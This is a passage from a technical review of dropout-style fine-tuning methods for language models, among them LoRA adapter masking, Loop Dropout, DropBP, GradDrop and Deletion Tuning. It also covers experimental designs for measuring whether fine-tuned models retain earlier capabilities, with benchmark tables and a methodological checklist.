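The penalty is zero when $BA = 0$, where the weights equal the pretrained weights. This is the same penalty as Mixout's, with the weight change restricted to low rank. LoRA needs no second copy of the pretrained weights, because the frozen ones serve as the reference point.

The earlier two-unit model, with $h = (2,1)$ and pretrained weights $(0.5, 1)$, predicts 2. If the correct answer stays at 2, fine-tuning with ordinary masking at a drop rate of 0.1 lowers the prediction to 1.89, while masking only the update leaves it at 2. If the new task requires an answer of 3, ordinary masking gives 2.84 and masking the update gives 2.95. Ordinary masking shrinks the whole prediction by about 5%, while masking the update shrinks only the change from 2 to 3 by that proportion.

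The protection is weak at the common rate of 0.05, where the factor $p/(1-p)$ is only 0.053, so a modest improvement on the new task can outweigh the penalty. As with ordinary masking, there is also no penalty on changes to the weights of inputs that are inactive in the fine-tuning data. In full fine-tuning, these weights get no gradient if the input is always zero on the new data. In LoRA, however, column $i$ of $BA$ is $B$ times column $i$ of $A$, and $A$ starts at random values, so $B$ also changes the weights on inactive inputs as it grows to fit the new task. The dropout penalty does not limit these changes, which may affect older abilities.

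In *Loop Dropout*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested input dropout as a baseline for their own method. They trained Ouro-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, for two passes over about 7,000 GSM8K problems. At a learning rate of 0.0001, accuracy was 79.5% with a drop rate of 0.1 and 80.7% without dropout. At three times that learning rate, dropout scored 0.3 points higher than no dropout on a corrected version of the test and 1.0 point higher on a version with altered problems. These scores all measure the new task, so they do not show whether the penalty preserved any of the model's earlier abilities.

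### Switching off whole adapters

The random switch can also act on a layer's entire adapter. If $F_\ell(x; W)$ is the full computation of layer $\ell$, including its residual connections, and $\Delta_\ell$ is the adapter's change to the weights, the training update is

$$x_{\ell+1} = F_\ell\Big(x_\ell;\; W_\ell + \frac{b_\ell}{1-p}\,\Delta_\ell\Big)$$

When $b_\ell = 0$, the adapter in layer $\ell$ is off, and the layer computes the same function as before fine-tuning. In layer dropping, the same draw would remove the whole layer. If every adapter is off, the model is exactly the pretrained one, and the adapters receive no gradient from that pass because the loss does not depend on them.

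*AdapterDrop* (Rücklé and colleagues, 2021) removes the adapters from the lowest layers, varying the number of layers at random during training so that users can choose the number afterwards. The main benefit is speed. Frozen layers below the lowest adapter need no backward pass, and several tasks can share the output of those layers because it doesn't depend on the task. *Adapters Strike Back* (Steitz and Roth, 2024) applies stochastic depth to adapter branches in image models, dropping each branch independently.

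CoTo, a 2025 method, randomly switches LoRA adapters on and off layer by layer and makes activation more likely as training proceeds. Zhu and colleagues raised the probability that an adapter is active from 0.1 to 1 over the first 75% of training, then used ordinary LoRA for the rest. On average, about a third of the adapters are off over the run. CoTo does not rescale the active adapters by the inverse of the activation probability.

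This schedule lowers the drop rate from 0.9 to 0. Dropping layers this way disturbs a pretrained network most at the start, whereas dropping adapters at a high rate early on keeps the model close to its pretrained state and introduces the update gradually. But the last quarter of training has no randomness, so any restraint on the update during that period has to come from the weights that the earlier steps produced.

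### Loop Dropout

Zhu and colleagues work with looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times to get more computation from fewer weights. Ouro-1.4B has a block of 24 layers and runs it four times. A LoRA adapter on that block therefore also acts four times, each time on hidden vectors at a different stage of processing.

They found that ordinary LoRA learns an update that works mainly in the last loop. They trained an adapter on GSM8K, then switched it on in one loop at a time while keeping all four loops of the pretrained block running. Compared with the untuned model, the adapter cut the loss on test solutions by 32.4% when it was on only in the fourth loop, but by only 11.9% when it was on only in the first.

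Loop Dropout draws a random switch for each training example and each loop. With $h_t$ for the hidden vectors after loop $t$,

$$h_t = F\Big(h_{t-1};\; W + \frac{b_t}{1-p}\,\Delta\Big), \qquad t = 1,\dots,4$$

A single random draw for each loop applies to every adapted matrix and every token in that loop. At the default $p = 0.5$, the update in each loop is either dropped or doubled. On average, one pass in 16 has no active adapter in any loop. The finished model applies the update at normal strength in every loop, a configuration that never occurs during training.

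The table shows the adapter's effect in a single loop. The accuracies come from separate adapters, trained for one pass on 100,000 school-level problems from MetaMathQA, a larger mathematics dataset.

| Adapter active only in | Loss reduction, LoRA | Loss reduction, Loop Dropout | GSM8K accuracy, LoRA | GSM8K accuracy, Loop Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 11.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Loop 2 | 19.1% | 35.2% | 0.3% | 64.7% |
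| Loop 3 | 26.5% | 35.9% | 2.6% | 86.2% |
| Loop 4 | 32.4% | 35.7% | 6.1% | 86.2% |

The gap in loss reduction between the first and last loops narrowed from 20.5 to 4.9 percentage points. With Loop Dropout, applying the adapter only in the third or fourth loop did about as well as applying it in all four (86.5%). LoRA's near-zero accuracies probably exaggerate its weakness, because the scoring program looks for the phrase "The answer is:" and a model that solves the problem but has not learned the format gets no credit.

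Loop Dropout also helped when the adapter was active in every loop, as it is in normal use. The next table includes MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems much harder than the training data. LoRA Dropout, a separate method from 2024, masks parts of the low-rank matrices, here with four different masks per training step.

| Method (Ouro-1.4B) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
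| LoRA | 85.3% | 38.9% | 111 minutes |
| CoTo | 85.6% | 37.8% | 94 minutes |
| LoRA Dropout | 85.8% | 42.1% | 445 minutes |
| Loop Dropout | 86.5% | 47.5% | 129 minutes |

CoTo saved 15% of the training time without a clear change in accuracy. Loop Dropout took about 17% longer than LoRA, and its benefit depended on inverse scaling. In a comparison at a single learning rate, plain LoRA scored 40.1% on MATH-500, the random switches without scaling scored 39.3%, and the full method scored 44.0%. Replacing each example's four switches with their average, so that the strength of the update varied between examples but not between loops, gave 38.6%. The useful part was therefore training the update in different combinations of loops. Lowering the drop rate from 0.75 to 0 during training brought no benefit. At two learning rates, it gave GSM8K accuracies of 81.0% and 79.4%, compared with 81.7% and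 81.3% for a constant drop rate of 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the MATH-500 gain as better transfer from school problems to competition problems. However, Ouro may already have been able to solve many competition problems, and Loop Dropout may have preserved more of this ability. They give no scores for the untuned model, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. In a separate run on general instructions, MMLU was 68.6% with LoRA and 68.9% with Loop Dropout. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores were 71.2% with LoRA and 70.8% with Loop Dropout. Neither difference suggests much effect on retention.

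Most language models are not looped, which limits how far these results apply to them. Loop Dropout also raised MATH-500 accuracy by more than six points when each loop had its own adapter, so the benefit does not depend on sharing one adapter. The loops in those runs still shared the pretrained block, however, whereas the layers of an ordinary transformer all have different weights. CoTo is closer to what one would do in an ordinary model, and it showed no gain here.

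### Dropping only the backward pass

Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes gradients. Woo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *DropBP*, run every block in the forward pass and randomly skip blocks in the backward pass. Let $g$ be the gradient at a block's output and $J$ the derivatives of the block's correction with respect to its input. DropBP passes back

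$$g_{\text{in}} = g + b\,J^\top g$$

where $b$ is 0 with probability $p$. When $b = 0$, the gradient returns through the residual connection only, the block's trainable weights get no gradient, and the computer need not store the block's intermediate results. The loss is still that of the full network.

Applying the randomness only to the update makes the gradient less accurate. The exact gradient is a sum over every route back through the network, and each route passes through some blocks and bypasses others. A route through $k$ blocks is kept with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at a drop rate of 0.875 a route through two blocks contributes in only one step in 64. Woo and colleagues measured these contributions in LLaMA2-7B and found that short routes carry most of the gradient, which would explain why the approximation works.

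The method sets each block's drop rate according to its sensitivity. After 10% of training, it measures how much skipping each block changes the size of the gradients elsewhere, then gives lower drop rates to the most sensitive blocks, which are generally the first and last. With LLaMA2-13B at an average drop rate of 0.875, this raised common-sense accuracy to 67.7%, from 66.6% with uniform rates.

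They fine-tuned LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Alpaca and Dolly, two instruction datasets. Unlike most papers on training efficiency, theirs includes scores for the untuned models on tests that the training data did not target, so it gives some information about retention. The results for LLaMA2-7B on Alpaca are:

| Method | MMLU | Common sense (six tests) | Training time |
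|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.7% | 64.9% | – |
| LoRA | 44.7% | 66.0% | 2.2 hours |
| LoRA with DropBP at 0.5 | 44.7% | 65.9% | 1.7 hours |
| LoRA with DropBP at 0.875 | 43.7% | 66.4% | 1.3 hours |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.7% | 65.7% | 2.0 hours |
| Full fine-tuning with DropBP at 0.875 | 44.7% | 65.6% | 0.8 hours |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered MMLU by only one point, so there was little forgetting to prevent, and DropBP did not recover that point at the rates shown. LLaMA2-70B scored 68.3% on MMLU before fine-tuning, 68.3% after QLoRA and 68.8% with DropBP at a rate of 0.875. The reduction in memory use is much clearer than any effect on retention. On LLaMA3-8B with LoRA, memory use fell from 57 to 32 gigabytes at the highest rate.

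Woo and colleagues also tried dropping layers in the forward pass, using LayerDrop and Progressive Layer Dropping with LoRA on LLaMA2-7B. Common-sense accuracy was 58.7% with LayerDrop and 61.0% with Progressive Layer Dropping, compared with 65.9% for DropBP, when each method saved a quarter of the computation. The untuned model scored 64.9%, so fine-tuning with missing layers made it worse at these tasks. This is a single comparison, run by the developers of DropBP, a competing method, but the difference is too large to be ordinary noise.

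### Randomly choosing which weights learn

GradDrop, from O'Neill and Dutta (2023), in *Gradient Sparsification For Masked Fine-Tuning of Transformers*, goes one step further and leaves the backward pass intact too. After computing all the gradients, it sets a random 20% of them to zero and applies inverse scaling to the rest:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\frac{m\odot g}{1-p}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The average of the masked gradient is $g$, so under plain gradient descent the expected step from any given point is the same as without masking. There is no extra term that favours the pretrained weights. The masks do not keep many weights unchanged either, because each step draws new ones. At a drop rate of 0.2, the chance that a given weight misses ten steps in a row is about one in ten million. GradDrop saves no computation, since it discards gradients that the computer has already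 calculated.

O'Neill and Dutta tested GradDrop on XLM-R Large, a multilingual relative of BERT. They fine-tuned the model in English on XNLI, which extends the MNLI task to other languages, and tested it in English and 14 other languages. Average accuracy was 79.3% with standard fine-tuning and 80.0% with GradDrop. A variant that freezes random whole layers at each step scored 79.2% on XNLI, but it raised the average on a news-classification task in five languages from 83.2% to 84.2%.

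The standard fine-tuning runs used ordinary dropout at the same rate as GradDrop, so the comparison is between masking activations and masking gradients. Masking gradients was slightly better on average. The scores in languages other than English also partly test retention, because the model's knowledge of Swahili or Thai came from pretraining and fine-tuning on English data could have damaged it. GradDrop was ahead by about 0.7 points over the 14 languages, but this could also mean that the model learned the task better, and O'Neill and Dutta did not test unrelated abilities.

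LISA, a 2024 method, randomly chooses a few middle layers to unfreeze, trains them for a set number of steps together with the embeddings and the output layer, and then chooses again. All layers still run forward. The method is meant to save memory, since the optimiser keeps running averages only for the layers being trained. LISA can therefore update the original weights with memory use closer to LoRA's. Frozen layers don't change, whereas AdamW can cause drift in a skipped layer. But over a long run most layers are trained at some point, and nothing returns them to their pretrained values afterwards.

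### Skipping frozen layers with their adapters

DropPEFT is a form of layer dropping, although it resembles adapter dropping. As described in *Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Layer Dropout* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), it omits a skipped layer's frozen pretrained weights and adapter from both the forward and backward passes, and does not use inverse scaling. Freezing the pretrained weights does not help when their layer is skipped, because the model is not using them.

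The purpose of doing this is to reduce computation and memory use. In federated fine-tuning, phones and other small devices train on their owners' data and send only the adapter updates to a central server. Even with LoRA, every device must run the full network forward and store its intermediate results. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DropPEFT cut computation per round from about 56 to 30 minutes and memory from 18.7 to 11.2 gigabytes. An automatic search adjusts the drop rates during training, favouring those that raise accuracy fastest.

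Wang and colleagues recommend a drop rate of $\ell/(L+1)$ for layer $\ell$ of $L$ when developers prefer a fixed pattern. In a 24-layer model, the drop rate averages 50% across layers and reaches 96% at the last one. This would severely disturb a pretrained language model that relies on its last layer.

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models with 12 or 24 layers, using three classification tasks. Final accuracy was 0.8 to 5.3 points higher than with the competing methods, and training reached a target accuracy 1.3 to 6.3 times faster. The accuracy gain may not come from dropping layers, because DropPEFT also lets each device keep some layers of its own, and the test data on each device resembled its training data. The measures they list are accuracy on the new task, time, memory, energy and network traffic. These would not show whether a model that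 classifies news topics well had become much worse at other tasks.

### Deletion Tuning: a learned mask

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, also use a mask, but training decides what it removes. Their method, Deletion Tuning, freezes the pretrained weights and gives each weight in the gate matrices of the feed-forward blocks a trainable score $G_{ij}$. During training, the weights in use are

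$$\tilde W_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\sigma(\alpha G_{ij})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The constant $\alpha$ increases over the run until the function is practically a step. The finished model keeps a weight if its score is positive and sets it to zero otherwise. The scores start from a rough measure of each weight's importance with some random variation, but there are no random draws during training and the same mask applies in use.

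The main experiments used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, to train Llama models on GSM8K. The random sparse method in the table picks 0.05% of all weights at random before training and updates only those.

| GSM8K accuracy | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.2% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 59.3% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
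| Random sparse tuning | 58.6% | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| Deletion Tuning | 54.4% | 81.5% | 83.6% |

Deletion Tuning removed fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights in each run. These weights had to be chosen by training, since a standard pruning rule without training left accuracy close to the untuned model's. The finished mask for the 8-billion-parameter model is 8.4 megabytes, compared with about 30 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy. Training needs more memory than LoRA does, because every weight in the gate matrices has its own score.

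Lu and colleagues measured earlier capabilities directly by tracking average accuracy on six benchmarks that the training did not target, covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. With Deletion Tuning, average accuracy stayed within one point of the untuned model's throughout training at all three model sizes. Full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points lower, and LoRA and random sparse tuning lost up to 5.4 points. The 1-billion-parameter model may have forgotten less with Deletion Tuning partly because it learned less, but the 8-billion-parameter model learned just as much.

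They also measured how far each model's token probabilities on GSM8K had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence stayed at or below 0.05 with Deletion Tuning, but reached 0.4 to 1.3 with LoRA and random sparse tuning and as much as 1.5 with full fine-tuning. Earlier research found that this measure predicts forgetting.

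### What this implies for random masks

The random sparse method changed about as few weights as Deletion Tuning but caused much more forgetting, which is evidence against the idea that leaving most weights alone protects a model. Masks that change at every step, as in GradDrop, do not even keep the number of changed weights small.

Lu and colleagues conclude that deletion itself keeps forgetting low. A plausible reason is that deletion changes each weight less. Deleting a weight changes it by its own value, and most weights in these models are no larger than a few hundredths. Random sparse tuning can set a weight to any value, and at its learning rate of 0.001, AdamW could move a weight by up to about 0.35 over the 348 training steps. But the two methods also differ in how they choose weights and in which matrices they can change. Testing a method that learns which weights to change but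 can give them any value, or one that only deletes weights chosen at random, would help separate these explanations. The retention results also come only from reinforcement learning, so they may not hold for supervised fine-tuning, where Lu and colleagues measured only the new tasks.

Randomness in the forward pass, which random sparse tuning does not use, may still help. The theoretical case is strongest for masking a LoRA branch. This adds a penalty that grows with the adapter's effect on a layer's output for the new task's data, and the KL divergence measures a related quantity for the whole model. GradDrop and LISA have no such penalty. None of the studies above varied the LoRA drop rate while tracking the model's earlier abilities, so they do not show whether the penalty is strong enough to matter.

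The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models is easy to measure in a LoRA run, because switching the adapter off recovers the original model and one extra forward pass gives its probabilities. Someone choosing between drop rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 can compare the divergence at equal new-task accuracy, then run a few older benchmarks on the candidates that look best.

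## Testing whether earlier capabilities survived

A test of whether dropout protected a model's earlier abilities has to measure those abilities before and after fine-tuning, and compare runs with and without dropout that learned the new task equally well. Giving the runs the same number of training steps doesn't ensure this, because dropout changes how much a model learns in a given number of steps. The examples below use unit masking, but the same test works for layer dropping.

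### Choosing the earlier capabilities

The broadest measure is the loss on held-out text from the pretraining corpus. Most developers of open models do not publish that corpus, so a substitute is needed. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used two substitutes for the pretraining corpus of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the public training text of OLMo 3 and text that Llama generated itself. Given only a start-of-document marker, Llama produced passages that resemble pretraining text, such as a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Marek and colleagues used both kinds of text for replay, but they can also be used to measure the loss.

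Self-generated text has a convenient property. Write $\pi$ for the original model and $\theta$ for the fine-tuned one, and average over texts $x$ that the original model generates:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\pi(x)\big] = \text{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The rise in loss equals the KL divergence between the two models. It can't be negative, so any change in the predictions counts as a loss, even a harmless or useful one. Finding out which changes matter requires benchmarks.

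The usual benchmarks can miss large losses of capability. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%.

CapTrack sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups: what a model can do when well prompted, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. Thede and colleagues applied it to seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, fine-tuned for one pass on 60,000 example answers, half of them from law or medicine. Many of the largest changes were in areas that knowledge tests do not cover. Gemma models refused requests that left out some information much more often, and their compliance score on such requests fell by 54.9%. Gemma and Llama answers became over a third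 less verbose. Llama models lost up to 29.4% on multilingual tests and 16.6% on tracking a conversation over several turns. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Some of these changes may be welcome. For example, a legal assistant might be better with shorter answers. It is best to decide before training which changes will count as losses. A reasonable set of tests would cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, other languages and multi-turn conversations, and also track refusals and answer length.

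Running all of these on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that the losses Qwen2.5-14B suffered on different earlier capabilities were highly correlated across 34 fine-tuning settings for each of three tasks. A few benchmarks may therefore be enough to rank the settings, with the full selection run only on the best ones. The original model must be tested on the same benchmarks under the same conditions. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses identical evaluation settings for the base model and every fine-tuned checkpoint.

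### Why a single pair of runs misleads

The following numbers are invented. Three runs start from the same pretrained model and train for the same number of steps:

| Run (illustrative) | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| Dropout | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| No dropout, lower learning rate | 1.58 | 2.48 |

Dropout gave no benefit in these three runs. The second run, with dropout, had 0.10 less forgetting than the first but 0.08 higher loss on the new task. The third run reached the same new-task loss without dropout and had slightly less forgetting. Dropout only slowed learning, and a model that has learned less has often forgotten less too. An earlier checkpoint from the first run might have done just as well.

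A fair comparison uses the retention frontier, the best combinations of new-task and old-task loss that a method reaches across its settings. For method $m$ and a limit $a$ on the new-task loss, the frontier is

$$F_m(a) = \min\big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta) : \theta \text{ from method } m,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) \le a\big\}$$

Dropout helps at $a$ if the frontier with dropout is lower there than the frontier without it. In the example, the values at $a = 1.58$ are 2.50 with dropout and 2.48 without, so dropout does not help there. It could still help at another value of $a$, so the whole curve is worth plotting.

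To trace the curve for full fine-tuning of a model like Qwen3-4B, one could try learning rates of 0.000003, 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 at drop rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. Using three random seeds for each combination makes 36 runs, with several checkpoints saved from each. Each drop rate needs all four learning rates because the best learning rate may change with dropout.

The minimum in the formula favours whichever method had more runs, since each extra run is another chance of a lucky result. In this sweep, dropout is run at two drop rates, so it has twice as many runs as the baseline. Comparing one drop rate at a time with the baseline removes this advantage. Choosing the best checkpoints on one part of the evaluation data and reporting their losses on another also helps.

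Three seeds may be too few to detect small effects. If the old-task loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages over $n$ seeds has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 0.02$, this is 0.016 for three seeds, about as large as the difference of 0.02 in the example. Eight seeds would reduce it to 0.010. Using the same data order with and without dropout can reduce the noise further.

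### How the learning rate affects forgetting

The learning rate can change how much a model forgets even when the model learns the same amount. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that a changing schedule would not affect the comparison. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

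Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single updates. The hidden vectors rotate away from their original directions in proportion to the length of the step, but longer steps reduce the training loss less per unit of length. A run with long steps has therefore rotated the hidden vectors further by the time it reaches a given loss than a run with short steps. They matched runs on training loss, not on performance on new examples, so their curves are not quite the frontiers defined above.

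Marek and colleagues found the same pattern in 6-million-parameter models that they pretrained on English and fine-tuned to a fixed loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. A sweep should therefore train low-rate runs for longer, or they may never reach the new-task loss at which the methods are compared.

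There are exceptions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the following scores for Qwen3-14B-Base, fine-tuned on reasoning examples:

| Learning rate and passes | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 14.7% | 64.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.00005, one pass | 44.3% | 54.3% | 79.3% |
| 0.00001, one pass | 28.7% | 40.5% | 61.6% |
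| 0.00001, two passes | 39.0% | 41.6% | 63.6% |

In this case, the model learned less at the lower learning rate and lost more of its earlier capabilities, and a second pass barely helped. A single lower learning rate is therefore not a reliable baseline either, and the baseline needs a sweep over several rates.

### LoRA as a rival

Evaluations should also compare dropout with other ways of reducing forgetting, such as LoRA. The evidence on how much LoRA forgets is mixed. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues concluded that it learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, showed that this result depends on comparing the methods only at the learning rate where each learns best. They reproduced it under that condition when training Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Once they swept learning rates and included intermediate checkpoints,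 full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. In their GPT-2 experiments, every LoRA checkpoint had a full fine-tuning counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

Models kept more of their earlier capabilities when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining, whether that was AdamW or the newer Muon. Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning. All the runs in a dropout comparison should therefore use the same optimiser, preferably the one from pretraining.

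Other studies disagree with each other, partly because they match the methods differently:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in a row. Forgetting averaged 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned much less.
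- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B when they had learned about equally. On MMLU, the model learned 168 answers either way and lost 188 with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On MedQA, a medical test, LoRA lost more (286 against 264).
- *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large advantage for LoRA in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite photographs, accuracy on the new task was 97.2% with full fine-tuning and 95.2% with LoRA. The models kept 41.2% and 86.4% of their accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images.
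- Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in a 205-million-parameter language model. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, a hundredth of what O'Neill and colleagues recommend for LoRA, so this was probably not a fair test of it.

For language models, LoRA has little or no advantage in comparisons that account for how much each method learned. It still belongs in the test, with its own learning-rate sweep. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds per method. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset learning rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower.

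The adapter should also cover all the weight matrices. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025) found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but did worse when it covered only the attention blocks. Testing other kinds of adapter is less necessary, because *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six and found that plain LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings.

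### Replay as a rival

Replay is a tougher rival. It adds a second term to the training objective, computed on old text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Marek and colleagues pretrained their 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With $\lambda = 10$, the KL version nearly eliminated forgetting, and text generated by the model itself worked as well as the real pretraining data. Next-token replay was slightly worse.

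The choice of replay term mattered more when Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The KL version again prevented almost all the loss on three knowledge and science tests, with either OLMo 3's data or Llama's own text. Next-token replay on OLMo 3's data caused more forgetting than no replay. The researchers suggest that next-token replay made the model learn a second new distribution, whereas the KL term only trains it to keep its existing predictions.

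Even with replay, a 6-million-parameter model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish without losing English, apparently because it had no spare capacity. Replay also requires extra computation at every step, which the comparison should count. The replay text must not overlap with the text used to measure forgetting, or replay will look better than it is.

Penalising distance from the pretrained weights is another useful alternative to ordinary dropout, which doesn't use those weights as a reference point. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, this penalty cut the average drop on the older benchmarks from 9.6 to 5.4 points without lowering accuracy on the new facts.

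### Suppressed or erased

A model that scores lower after fine-tuning may have lost an ability, or it may have stopped using the ability while keeping most of what it needs for it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated the two cases with an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, and the six pairs work like synonyms. Four rounds of expansion turn one symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens.

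They trained a 12.6-million-parameter transformer on this language, deleted half of the alternatives for every symbol, and continued training on sequences that used only the rest. Then they tracked two things:

- how often the model used deleted alternatives when it generated sequences
- whether it still interpreted a deleted alternative in its input as a synonym of the others, judging by its hidden vectors and its predictions.

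The share of deleted alternatives in generated sequences soon fell from one half to almost zero, but the hidden vectors hardly changed until the model had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. During that interval, someone testing only the model's output would have concluded that it had forgotten the deleted alternatives, although it could still interpret them.

The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Suppression took a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and erasure a number proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues explain this by how the optimiser's steps, each of size about $\eta$, add up. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved by about $\eta t$ if the steps were in a consistent direction, but only by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their directions were random. Suppression follows the consistent part of the gradient, while erasure comes from noise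 that accumulates slowly. As a check, they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable. Suppression then levelled off, but erasure continued at the same pace.

This may be part of the reason why low learning rates preserve more of the earlier capabilities. If learning a new task also takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, a run at a tenth of the learning rate needs ten times as many steps, and its random drift is $\frac{\eta}{10}\sqrt{10t}$, or about 32% of what it was. If noise erases earlier capabilities, the noise from dropout might erase them faster. The effect could be small, because Adam keeps the size of its steps about the same however noisy the gradient is. Luo and colleagues trained without dropout, so its effect here is a guess.

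They also found that regularising towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented erasure, while weight decay could make it happen sooner. Neither changed how fast suppression happened.

The pattern also appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French text and then on English alone. The model stopped generating French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. When Luo and colleagues resumed bilingual training from step 100, French came back almost at once. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as learning French took in a model never trained on it. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained to use one code-formatting style, the pattern appeared only in some cases. All these experiments continued training on part of what the model had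 already learned, and fine-tuning on new material may erase old abilities sooner.

Earlier experiments had already shown that lost skills can return quickly. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, pretrained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again. Their control was a model that had never seen stories with twists. The clearest comparison is with a fine-tuned model that started at the same level as the control:

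| Retraining steps | Stories with a twist, skill removed by fine-tuning | Stories with a twist, skill never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The test of dropout can include the same step: briefly retraining models with and without dropout that have the same new-task loss on old text, and plotting each model's old-task loss against the number of steps. If two models start with the same old-task loss and one recovers much sooner, it probably kept more of the ability. But recovery time is an imperfect measure. In the artificial language, it began to rise while the hidden vectors were still intact, because longer fine-tuning had pushed the deleted alternatives to ever lower probabilities, which retraining had to undo first.

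Retraining results should appear alongside the ordinary scores, not replace them, because someone who uses the fine-tuned model as is cannot benefit from an ability that would return after 30 more training steps.

### Checklist

- Fix the list of earlier capabilities before training, and include some that knowledge tests miss.
- Test the original model under the same conditions as the fine-tuned ones.
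- Switch dropout off for every evaluation, including the new-task loss.
- Sweep the learning rate separately for each method, and give each method the same number of runs.
- Compare old-task loss at matched new-task loss.
- Run at least three seeds, and more if the difference is close to the variation between seeds.
- Include a lower learning rate, LoRA and replay among the rivals.
- Retrain the best candidates briefly on old text to see how fast lost abilities return.

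## Evidence on unit masking and forgetting

Since 2013, several studies have found that small networks forget less when trained with dropout. Most of these studies used dropout on every task, including the first, so they don't separate the effect of using it on the old task from the effect of using it on the new one. This matters for language models pretrained without dropout, because fine-tuning can add it only while the model learns the new task.

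### Small networks

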